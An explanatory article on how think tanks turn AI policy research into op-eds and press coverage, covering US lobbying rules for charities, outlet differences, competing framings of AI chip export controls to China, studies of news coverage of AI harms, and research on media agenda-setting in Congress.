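# Op-eds, press coverage and agenda-setting in AI policy

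## How a think tank's argument about AI gets published

A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces policy research and tries to shape what governments do. Several large American ones, including the Brookings Institution, the Cato Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, now work on artificial intelligence as well as trade, defence and other policy areas. Their researchers write long reports for specialists, then shorter articles for newspapers, magazines and policy websites.

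The most familiar short form is the op-ed, a signed opinion article by an outside author in a newspaper or magazine. The New York Times opened its page for such articles, opposite the editorial page, on 21 September 1970. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes the industry that has since grown up in Washington. Cato's scholars published 944 op-eds in 2015, 73 of them in top-ten newspapers. The American Enterprise Institute reported 3,385 for the same year, and the Brookings website listed 116 in top publications. Each organisation counted differently, so the figures show volume but are a poor guide to who did best. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of more than eight hundred articles, op-eds and reports in twelve months, on subjects including the rise of AI.

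### Why the law favours print

Most US think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They pay no income tax and their donors can deduct gifts, but in exchange Congress limits how much they may lobby. Under the default test, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which the tax agency, the IRS, judges by the time and money involved. MultiState, a government-relations firm, says "substantial" is usually read as about five per cent of activities. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its exemption and owe a tax of five per cent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe five per cent as well. A charity can instead choose a test based only on spending, with a ceiling that runs from 20 per cent of spending for small organisations to a flat $1 million for large ones, which is two per cent of spending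 for a think tank that spends $50 million a year.

Whether a communication counts towards the ceiling depends on its audience and wording. The federal rules for the spending test appear in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. Direct lobbying is a communication to a legislator, a legislator's staff or certain other officials that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A communication to the public is grass-roots lobbying only if it also encourages readers to act, for instance by telling them to contact a legislator or by naming undecided members. An ordinary op-ed does not do this. In one of the regulation's examples, an article praises a pending bill and recommends that the legislature enact it, but does not count as lobbying.

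Whether an argument counts as direct lobbying can depend on how it reaches a senator. An organisation that sends a committee unsolicited testimony against a bill is lobbying directly, but an editorial on the same bill in its newsletter is not direct lobbying if the senator receives it as a subscriber.

A separate exemption covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Such work may argue for a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and the organisation may send it to both newspapers and officials. If a report loses the exemption, its research costs and a share of overheads also count as lobbying spending, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). A think tank that later sends out its report with a request to write to Congress may have to count up to six months of the report's costs as lobbying spending. It can avoid this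 by distributing the report widely without the request, either beforehand or at the same time.

Tax law only partly explains why think tanks favor print. A researcher can hand a legislator a paper on AI risks that takes no view on any bill, or send a federal agency detailed proposals for a rule, and neither counts as lobbying. Being able to send proposals to agencies matters a good deal for AI, because agencies write the detailed rules on chip exports. But a meeting reaches only the people who agree to it. An article also reaches officials who would have declined a meeting, as well as reporters and donors, and there is no limit on how many articles a think tank can publish.

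### From report to congressional office

Suppose a think tank researcher has finished a sixty-page report arguing that Congress should require AI chip manufacturers to build in a way to check which country a chip is in, so that restricted chips are harder to smuggle abroad. Up to this point, the think tank controls nearly everything, including the question, the conclusion and the release date, though donors may have a say.

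The researcher now has to turn the sixty-page report into an op-ed that an editor will accept. USC Dornsife's *How to Write an Op Ed* (2023) advises academics to send a completed draft of about 750 words, which is too short to include most of the report's caveats. It also advises pitching at least a week before the news the piece concerns, because competition on breaking stories is fierce. For the chip report, that might mean the week before a committee hearing. Larger think tanks employ staff to edit and place op-eds, and smaller organisations often hire public relations firms. Coppock and colleagues asked informally about prices and heard figures of $5,000 to $25,000 for an op-ed, depending on the piece's sophistication and the outlet's prestige.

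An editor then decides whether to publish the piece. War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, has a rejection rate of about 95 per cent, according to its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*. It also refuses pitches from communications staff unless the author is a senior military or political leader. The odds at newspapers were no better twenty years ago. In Ohio State University's *Op-Ed Submission Guidelines*, a collection from the mid-2000s, the San Francisco Chronicle reports about 200 submissions a week for eight or fewer slots. Outlets also insist on exclusivity, so an author must try them one at a time. According to The New York Times' *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* (the paper's current name for op-eds), an author who hears nothing within three business days may go elsewhere. Waiting for two outlets this way takes more than a week, so an op-ed timed for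 a hearing can miss it.

Editing varies more than the outlets' prestige suggests. The New York Times requires an annotated copy with a source for each factual assertion, and will not print a fact it cannot verify. War on the Rocks often sends drafts to subject experts. Foreign Affairs, the best-known American magazine on foreign policy, has no fact checkers and relies on its authors for accuracy. But its editor, Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Publishing in a Polarized World* that an author who criticises a policy has to offer a better one whose own risks and costs do not cancel the benefit. The chip report would have to explain what location checks would cost and what happens when smugglers learn to defeat them.

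The editor usually decides the headline. The Washington Examiner asks authors to propose one in its *Guidelines for submitting an op-ed* (2026), but the editor doesn't have to use it. *Let's stop arguing with headlines that the writer didn't write* (2014), a column in the same outlet, concedes that editors sometimes write a headline that the author neither argues nor believes. In *The Writer of This Article Also Wrote This Headline and That's Rare*, The Dispatch quotes the scholar Tom Nichols on his own article in The Atlantic, "I did not write the headline. Most writers don't." A careful case for a pilot scheme could easily run under a headline about China stealing American chips, and an aide who reads only a list of the day's headlines would not see the author's argument.

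A newspaper's owner ranks above its editor and has the final say over its opinion pages, as Nieman Lab (2025) observed when Jeff Bezos announced that The Washington Post's would defend "personal liberties and free markets". Common Dreams' *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*, a hostile account, complains that the page has since promoted AI and data centres. An author who wants binding rules on AI companies could reasonably expect a cooler reception there than before. The page's direction may shift again, since Katz (2026) reported in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year* that the editor who carried out the change would leave on 31 August.

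After publication, the think tank sends the article to congressional offices, where staff decide what to do with it. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research finding that lawmakers routinely circulate op-eds to persuade one another during debates. Under the lobbying rules, if a senator's aide reads a published piece and writes to ask for more, a reply that takes a view on a specific bill is direct lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis.

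### The outlets

Foreign Affairs runs the longest pieces, typically three or four thousand words. Its core audience is officials and foreign-policy professionals, though Kurtz-Phelan says many online readers live outside the United States and many are under 35. It welcomes arguments about what governments should do. In *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* (2018), Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney found explicit policy prescriptions in 41 per cent of the articles they studied from Foreign Affairs and its competitor Foreign Policy, compared with fewer than nine per cent of peer-reviewed articles in the field.

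Lawfare, a website on law and national security edited by Benjamin Wittes, prefers drier articles. Its *Editorial Guidelines* call for legal or policy analysis at the core of every article and fair treatment of opposing views, and say that the site almost never runs op-eds. The chip researcher would do better there with an article on whether existing export law allows the government to require location checks.

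Both outlets have ties to the think tanks. The Council on Foreign Relations publishes Foreign Affairs, and Brookings publishes Lawfare jointly with the Lawfare Institute, according to InfluenceWatch, a critical watchdog site. "Placement" means getting an article, or a quotation from a researcher, published in an outlet one does not control, so the word fits these cases imperfectly. A Council fellow who writes for Foreign Affairs still has to satisfy its editor, who works for the same employer.

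Newspapers have a much larger and more general readership but give writers far less room. The Washington Post limits op-eds to 800 words, according to the University of Illinois Library. The Washington trade press, which includes Politico, Axios and Punchbowl News, has a small readership of people who work in and around Congress. Staff reporters write most of its coverage, much of which runs in daily newsletters, so a researcher is more likely to be quoted there than to write an article.

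| Outlet | Length in words | Main readers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | 3,000–4,000 | Officials, foreign-policy professionals, interested public | Considers submissions on a rolling basis |
| Lawfare | 1,500–3,000 | Lawyers, security specialists, patient non-experts | Often follows current events |
| War on the Rocks | 800–2,500 | Military, officials, scholars | One day to over a week for review and editing |
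| The New York Times | 800–1,200 | General public | Author may go elsewhere after three business days |
| Washington Examiner | About 600 | Followers of national politics | Wants a link to the news cycle |
| Trade press | A quotation or a short item | Congressional staff, lobbyists, officials | Often the same day |

### Op-eds, quotations and investigations

A researcher can also reach print by being quoted in a news story. The New York Times describes guest essays as a way for outsiders to address readers directly, without a reporter in between. In a news story, the reporter chooses what to ask, which quotes to use and what to put next to them. A researcher may talk for half an hour about location checks and see only one sentence published, next to one from a chip company that opposes the checks.

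Investigative reporting gives the researcher still less control. A reporter tracing smuggled AI chips might ask the researcher to interpret shipping records or explain what a chip can do, then confirm the findings elsewhere and publish without mentioning location checks. Such a story reveals a fact that officials did not know or had not admitted, which an op-ed seldom does. Writing op-eds does lead to work with reporters, and USC Dornsife tells academics that it helps establish them as trusted sources.

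### What a publication can achieve

The *agenda* is the short list of problems that a legislature or government is attending to at a given time. Export controls and the national security implications of AI were both on Congress's agenda in 2025 and 2026, judging by the briefings and testimony that the Council on Foreign Relations lists for its fellows. *Agenda-setting* means changing which problems are on the list, rather than what anyone decides about them. An article that prompted a committee's first hearing on chip smuggling would have set the agenda even if the members then rejected every remedy.

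A *frame* is a way of describing an issue that highlights a particular cause and particular stakes, and makes certain remedies seem natural. Tighter controls seem natural if the sale of an AI chip to a Chinese firm is described as a leak of military technology, but looser ones seem natural if it is described as revenue that pays for American research.

*Visibility* is how often the press publishes or cites a researcher or think tank. A chip specialist whom reporters quote every week is highly visible. *Access* is the chance to speak to decision-makers directly, through meetings, testimony, advisory roles or appointments. The Council's fellows had access when executive branch officials sought them out for briefings on AI. Access can also come without the press. For example, the Cato Institute's *2025 by the Numbers* counts 111 participants in a Cato fellowship programme for congressional staff.

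A publication can have four effects, and people who praise or dismiss op-eds often confuse them. It may lead officials or reporters to take up a problem they had been ignoring. It may change an opinion, as when a staff member who thought location checks unworkable decides they are worth a trial. It may change a decision, such as a vote, a rule or a budget. This effect is by far the hardest to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the article. And it may benefit the author. In a 2014 survey of 1,620 American scholars of international relations, Maliniak and colleagues found that respondents thought their institutions gave an op-ed or magazine article slightly more than a quarter of the weight of a top peer-reviewed article in tenure decisions. Most think-tank researchers cannot earn tenure, so they are more likely to gain visibility, access or their next job.

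The Council's own examples include a report on competition in new technologies, which its task force on economic security released in November 2025. The team briefed nearly thirty members of Congress, and by the Council's account several of the recommendations went into draft legislation. This is good evidence that the report got attention, but weaker evidence that it changed a decision, since a draft bill is not a law and the sponsors may have wanted the provisions already. Any influence also can't be credited to publication alone, because the team made the argument in person too.

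There are three competing views of what publishing usually achieves. The first is that press attention moves legislatures by putting problems on their agenda and sometimes by changing what they decide. The second is that publication mainly builds the author's reputation and access, and any influence on policy comes later and in private. The third is that reporters and op-ed writers mostly follow what officials are already doing.

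## How AI policy is framed for different outlets

Before pitching an article, a researcher has to decide what kind of problem AI is. Most writing on AI policy uses one or more of five frames.

| Frame | The problem | Who is responsible | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with China | China may overtake the United States in AI, partly with American chips | The Chinese government, smugglers, and American firms or officials who let chips through | Export controls, stricter enforcement, more computing power at home |
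| Economic growth and innovation | Rules and shortages hold back a useful technology | Regulators and the legislators who empower them | Lighter rules, research funding, technical education |
| Ethical and civil-rights harm | Automated decisions discriminate or invade privacy | The companies that build the systems and the police forces, banks and agencies that use them | Audits, disclosure, enforcement of discrimination and privacy law |
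| Child safety | Chatbots and image generators expose children to sexual material or dangerous advice | Companies that let minors use their products | Age checks, limits on companion chatbots, liability |
| Loss of control or catastrophe | Developers may build systems that nobody can control, or that help someone kill on a large scale | AI companies racing one another, and governments that allow it | Testing before release, licensing, a pause, international agreement |

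Legislators, like researchers, use these frames. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote use of American AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying the best chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

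The framing of AI as a competition predates the argument over chips. In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for this frame in more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that used it grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. Counting only "arms race" headlines would therefore have overstated how much the frame dominated press coverage.

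Writers who use the growth frame can start from the same facts and recommend the opposite policy. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) begins with a report on hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to buy advanced Nvidia chips. Many policymakers saw the report as a reason to tighten export controls, but Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, thinks the controls are hurting America. The foundation's supporters include corporations, and critics use the term "narrative capture" for cases where companies get their preferred description of AI accepted as the ordinary one.

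Many of the best-known cases in the civil-rights frame came from investigative reporters. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives two examples, the Dutch child-benefit scandal and COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Cases like these have identifiable victims, as child-safety cases do. Writers about loss of control mostly have to argue from tests, near misses and forecasts, so their arguments depend more on whether readers trust the forecaster.

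### Chip controls in three outlets

Export controls on AI chips show how much an argument can change between outlets. The policy has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below earlier limits, but reversed the decision a few months later. In December it said it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began judging applications case by case. The November rule then tightened a different part of the system. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

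Three pieces from this period can reasonably be compared because all favour strong controls and each has an author at a think tank. Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote an essay for Foreign Affairs on bargaining with China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) for Lawfare. *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*, by Buchanan and Matt Pottinger, attacked the H200 decision in The New York Times a week after it was made. Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution. The authors and dates differ, so readership cannot explain every contrast between the pieces.

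Levin introduces export controls through the 2025 trade war, in which the United States agreed to forgo new controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities. The CNAS piece mentions the race with China and by its third sentence is discussing how the government investigates violations. Newspaper writers tend to start from the news. Buchanan and Pottinger's headline mentions the president, and Miller's (2025) Washington Post op-ed, *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, opens with presidential tweets, summits and White House dinners for chief executives. The Post identifies Chris Miller only by his book, *Chip War*, which probably means more to its readers than an institutional title would.

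The evidence also changes from outlet to outlet. Levin draws on diplomatic history, citing the export controls that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used against the Chinese military's use of American technology, Beijing's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, and human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The CNAS article in Lawfare lists known methods of evasion, such as smuggling, shell companies and transshipment (sending goods through a third country to hide their destination). Buchanan and Pottinger close with a story from 2017, when China's premier, Li Keqiang, told Trump that China would come to dominate every technology and that America would export little more than soybeans and corn.

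Pottinger has also made the case to Congress, which gives a rough check on how much the audience matters. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he quoted Chinese AI scientists who admitted that their country was short of computing power (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Those admissions are better evidence about chips than the 2017 remark about soybeans, but the remark is easier for newspaper readers to remember.

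Levin writes that the United States stands to lose a tool it used against China on AI and many other issues. The CNAS piece warns that America could lose the AI race for lack of enforcement, even though it has the chips, talent and capital. Buchanan and Pottinger put the stakes highest, writing that the future depends on which country leads in AI.

The requests to government vary in scope with the outlet. Levin's account implies that Washington should stop trading away export controls in negotiations, which is advice to a president and senior diplomats. The Lawfare piece recommends using intelligence to find smuggling networks before the chips move, a step an official could start on next week. Buchanan and Pottinger argue against a single presidential decision, which a reader can oppose without knowing anything about licensing.

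### The same people in different places

Comparing different authors leaves some doubt about what caused the differences. There is less doubt when the same person or institution made the argument in more than one place.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is the clearest example. He told The New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts" and that "we are literally handing away our advantage." In a January 2026 article for Foreign Affairs, which had room for the assumption behind that verdict, Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote more conditionally. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes both, and explains that in the article much of the case for chip controls depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. If it accelerates, even a short lead might be decisive and worth a great deal of lost revenue.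 If it levels off, keeping the world's customers on American technology matters more.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment has also addressed the audiences of both Foreign Affairs and Lawfare. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs, describes how competition between America and China could leave most other countries behind. On a Lawfare podcast, Winter-Levy and two other think tank fellows discussed an earlier deal that let Nvidia sell chips to China in return for giving the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. They discussed strategy there too, but the host also asked whether the government's share was an unconstitutional tax on exports.

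CNAS also adapts its writing to the outlet. On its own website, CNAS (2026) worked through the January rule clause by clause. The rule caps exports of each chip to China at half its American sales, and CNAS calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. In The Wall Street Journal (2025), CNAS warned that China "isn't a normal client" and would copy foreign suppliers and then displace them. Khawam's Lawfare article contains nearly the same chip figure, so the technical version reached other writers, even though few newspaper readers would have looked it up.

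Lawfare articles sometimes do not use the competition frame at all. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, sets aside the geopolitical merits of selling chips and argues that the government's 25 per cent cut of H200 sales is illegal. Congress has forbidden any fee for processing an export licence, but the administration collects the money as an import duty by requiring chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group rather than a think tank, calls this a disguised fee and an unauthorised tax. Dong's remedy is a lawsuit, and the article lists possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies and some states.

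Khawam treats the same sales as a question of whether Congress or the president controls export policy. He writes about the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, which would give Congress time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The bill's drafters borrowed this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that law and none has stopped a sale, but Khawam argues that the notice requirement gives Congress bargaining power long before a vote. An 800-word newspaper op-ed could hardly include all this detail, and leaving it out would probably make the bill sound like a ban.

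### One frame, opposite remedies

People who frame AI policy as a competition with China can still disagree about which policies to adopt. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, used this frame to defend selling chips to China. On this view, the United States keeps leverage if Chinese AI systems run on American chips, whereas refusing to sell gives Huawei a protected market.

In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, a Washington Times op-ed, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute also called the looser policy sensible. He placed the contest in data centres, electricity and the worldwide spread of AI models rather than in chips. Hsu (2026) closes by calling for targeted export controls and standards for the use of foreign AI models in sensitive settings. Hsu and Pottinger both want America to win, but an official who accepted that the problem is a race would still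 have to choose between their positions.

The government's language is also compatible with both policies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, promised in its announcement of the remote-access rule both to stop China from getting around the restrictions and to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology. An official could cite the first aim to refuse a sale and the second to approve it.

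A scandal can make one remedy look obvious for a while. In November 2026 the press widely reported allegations that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, along with spying allegations and stories about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), wants to end all AI chip exports to China. CFR lists at least 14 appearances by McGuire in outside media between 17 and 24 November, in outlets ranging from Bloomberg and Lawfare to the podcast Pod Save America. MS NOW's headline attributed to McGuire the view that the problem was sales to Chinese shell companies, "not affairs". *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), published on the American Enterprise Institute's site, used the same events to make a request to legislators.

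In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argued that the coverage took for granted that export controls were wise and left only the question of who had undermined them. Mueller thinks the controls push Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers and so build up the rival that Washington fears. Whether or not he is right about chips, he identifies a real problem with successful framing, which is that people stop arguing about the underlying policy.

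### What the news covers

Op-eds are a small part of what the public reads about AI. The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers online news from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to find articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The final set contains 12,385 articles from 105 outlets. An article can fall into several categories, and the percentages are shares of the articles about harm, not of all AI news.

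| Harm reported (% of articles) | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

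In some of these categories, coverage differed more by political leaning within the United States than by country. Outlets on the right reported social, economic and environmental harm in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 36.7 per cent on the left and 40.2 per cent on the centre-right. Outlets on the right had the highest share of articles reporting malicious use (43.1 per cent, against 36.2 per cent on the left) and, less predictably, discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent, against 24.9 per cent on the left).

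The examples explain that last result. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI models that they considered biased against conservatives, and about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. Both groups reported on bias, but an editor on one side would probably reject the other side's op-ed about it. The right-leaning sample is small, at roughly 460 articles, so its exact percentages may be imprecise.

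A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), extends the work to 16,312 articles about harm from 157 outlets in 27 countries. Of these articles, 50.6 per cent reported societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 per cent reported legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Content safety risks, which include AI-generated child abuse material, accounted for 8.3 per cent, existential risk for 7.2 per cent and environmental risks for 1.9 per cent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent).

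These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. GPT-4o scored only 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of sorting accuracy in the 27-country study, compared with 0.90 in the six-country one. The researchers reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o identified at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. The two studies also share their authors and their source of articles, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the articles the researchers tried to collect, so the newspapers and magazines where think tanks most want to publish are probably under-represented.

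Neither study has a separate category for competition with China, and neither counts articles about AI's benefits, so they can't show how common the two most important frames in the chip debate are. They also don't show that readers encountered AI mainly as a threat, because only about four in ten of the articles the researchers collected reported any harm.

### From a common frame to a policy

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) gives the best evidence that a frame can be popular and still change little. Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, all of which the US federal government had identified as important. He coded the problems and solutions in each document, how it framed AI, and the events and statistics cited to show that a problem was urgent.

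The documents' broad statements often discussed ethics, with a degree of attention that Schiff calls possibly unprecedented for technology policy. But the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and most of their specific proposals were the traditional ones of research funding, military preparation, access to data and a larger technical workforce. Some ethical concerns were kept but justified on other grounds. Officials recommended trustworthy AI, for example, partly because consumers would be more willing to buy it. Almost all the documents called for public participation, yet most of the concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

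Schiff's explanation draws on the Multiple Streams Framework, a theory of agenda-setting in which problems, solutions and political conditions develop partly separately, and an issue reaches the agenda when somebody connects them. Privacy did comparatively well because it seemed to have technical fixes, while inequality did worse, perhaps because serious remedies would have conflicted with the government's commitment to innovation. Agencies also tended to interpret general ethical language through the tools and habits they already had. Schiff offers these explanations as preliminary, and strategy documents from before ChatGPT are an imperfect guide to what officials do now.

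Still, the explanation fits the chip debate well. Officials persuaded by the competition frame already had a law, a licensing bureau and a list of controlled products, so they could act within weeks. The chip researcher with a report on location checks would benefit from these existing powers. A colleague who wanted fairer hiring software might get more sympathetic coverage but find no agency with a clear duty to act on it. But the reversals on the H20 and H200 show that officials can also use these powers to loosen controls, so persuading them to treat chips as a matter of competition does not guarantee tighter controls.

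### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harm

Some critics think the loss-of-control frame does harm. In June 2023, Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that attention is limited, so each article about extinction leaves less of it for people AI is already harming. If so, a think tank that published on catastrophe would be undermining its colleagues who work on civil rights.

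In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

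This is good evidence against crowding out in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence against crowding out in a legislature, because a person can worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can hold two hearings at the same time. The participants also weren't officials, although other researchers have tested differently framed emails on legislators.

The other evidence gives the critics only limited support. Existential risk appeared in about 7 per cent of the articles about harm in the 27-country study, far behind jobs, deception and discrimination, though its share may well have risen since 2024. In the federal documents that Schiff studied, ethical concerns gave way mainly to economic growth and national security. Civil-rights researchers who want to know which frames occupy policymakers in Washington would do better to start with those two than with extinction.

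## The view that press attention moves legislatures

People who believe that the press influences legislatures start from the limits on a legislature's time. A congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, so a week on chip smuggling leaves less time for hiring software. Congress rarely acts on a problem nobody there is thinking about, so in their view coverage can matter a great deal without changing anyone's opinion of a bill.

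### From the front page to the committee room

Research on the subject began with a study of voters during the 1968 presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and compared the issues those voters thought most important with the issues the news covered most. The two lists matched almost perfectly. In 1972 McCombs and Shaw argued that the press can set the public's agenda even when it doesn't change anyone's opinion. The lists could also have matched because voters and reporters were both following the candidates, and researchers have been trying to separate those explanations ever since.

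Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the idea to government in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Congress may ignore a problem for years and then take it up in a rush, even if the problem has grown only gradually. In a later book, they developed the explanation that attention is scarce and hard to move. Members compete to fill a limited number of hearing slots with their favourite issues, and ignoring a new signal is easier than dropping an old commitment. They call this friction. When a signal becomes strong enough, though, there is what they call a cascade, in which members realise they have neglected something and hurry to catch up, each watching what the others do.

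Suppose newspapers run a week of front-page stories about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice. Constituents read them, and members of Congress expect questions at home. In Balles, Matter and Stutzer's (2025) account, voters judge politicians only on what they have noticed, so a fact can be public for years without mattering to a politician. Then one member announces a bill, and rivals with no particular interest in chatbots do not want to look slow. Someone asks a committee chair for a hearing, and the chair has to agree, find a date and give at least a week's public notice, so the hearing may come a month or more after the stories.

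### Media storms and congressional hearings

If this account is right, coverage should matter more when there is suddenly a lot of it. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, using American data from 1996 to 2006. The data covered 31,034 front-page stories from The New York Times and 15,435 congressional hearings, each assigned to a single policy topic such as health or crime. For 16 domestic topics, they calculated each topic's monthly share of the front page and of hearings.

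They define a *media storm* as coverage of one matter that grows by at least 150 per cent from one week to the next, fills at least 20 per cent of the front page and lasts at least a week. They concede that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The front page carried about 54 stories a week in these years, so a storm needed roughly eleven of them. Sixty-one domestic storms qualified, including the Columbine school shooting, Hurricane Katrina and the court battle over Terri Schiavo's feeding tube.

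Their model predicts a topic's share of hearings in a given month. Leaving out the control terms, it looks like this:

hearings = topic's usual level + 0.26 × coverage − 2.40 × storms + 0.13 × coverage × storms

Here "coverage" is the topic's average percentage share of the front page over the previous three months, and "storms" is the number of those months with a storm on the topic. The controls cover hearings on the topic one month and twelve months earlier, the share of Americans who told the pollster Gallup that the topic was the country's most important problem, and how much a few big stories dominated the front page.

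With no media storm, one extra percentage point of coverage is associated with a 0.26-point increase in the share of Congress's hearings. The increase is 0.39 points with one storm month and 0.53 points, about twice as large, with two. A percentage point of coverage is about seven front-page stories over three months. Seven more stories are associated with about 0.3 of an extra hearing in the following month, or nearly half a hearing if there has been a storm.

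A storm makes each story count for more, but the equation also includes a negative term for storms. By these coefficients, a storm has a net positive effect only when the topic fills more than about 18 per cent of the front page over three months, which very few topics ever do. In a simpler version of the model, storms had no significant effect beyond that of the amount of coverage. When Walgrave and colleagues analysed storm and non-storm months separately, they found a larger gap, 0.68 against 0.20, but with so few storms the difference was only marginally significant. The evidence for an extra effect of storms is therefore thinner than the evidence that coverage precedes hearings, which is solid.

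The full model also explains only about 5 per cent of the month-to-month variation within topics, so a committee's calendar depends mostly on other factors.

Public concern, as Gallup measured it, did not predict hearings once the model included press coverage. This fits poorly with the part of the theory that says coverage influences members through their constituents. Members may be reacting to what they expect voters to care about, or to each other, before any change appears in the polls.

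For AI policy, the study's most important limit is its choice of topics. Walgrave and colleagues left out defence, foreign trade and international affairs because earlier research had found that Congress and the press interact differently on foreign matters. Chip export controls would fall under one of those headings, so the results apply more naturally to a hearing on chatbots and children, or on discrimination by hiring software, than to a hearing on location checks for chips.

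### What a Granger test can and cannot show

Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge that coverage might come before hearings without causing them. They treat the press as one source of information about real events and do not claim that it has an independent effect. They did, however, use a Granger causality test to check which series tended to move first.

A *Granger test* asks whether the past of one series helps to predict another. For coverage and hearings it compares two forecasts of this month's hearings:

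forecast A: hearings = a + b × past hearings

forecast B: hearings = a + b × past hearings + c × past coverage

Coverage "Granger-causes" hearings if past coverage and past hearings together predict hearings better than past hearings alone, by more than chance would explain. The researcher then swaps the two series and tests whether past hearings help to predict coverage. The F statistic measures how much the extra information improves the forecast, relative to the error that remains.

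In the 1996–2006 data, coverage predicted hearings (F = 5.98) and hearings predicted coverage (F = 3.87). Walgrave and colleagues took the difference as a sign that the press influenced Congress more than the reverse. But F is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than to the size of an effect, so the comparison is suggestive at most. Each result also shows only that the relationship held for at least one of the topics.

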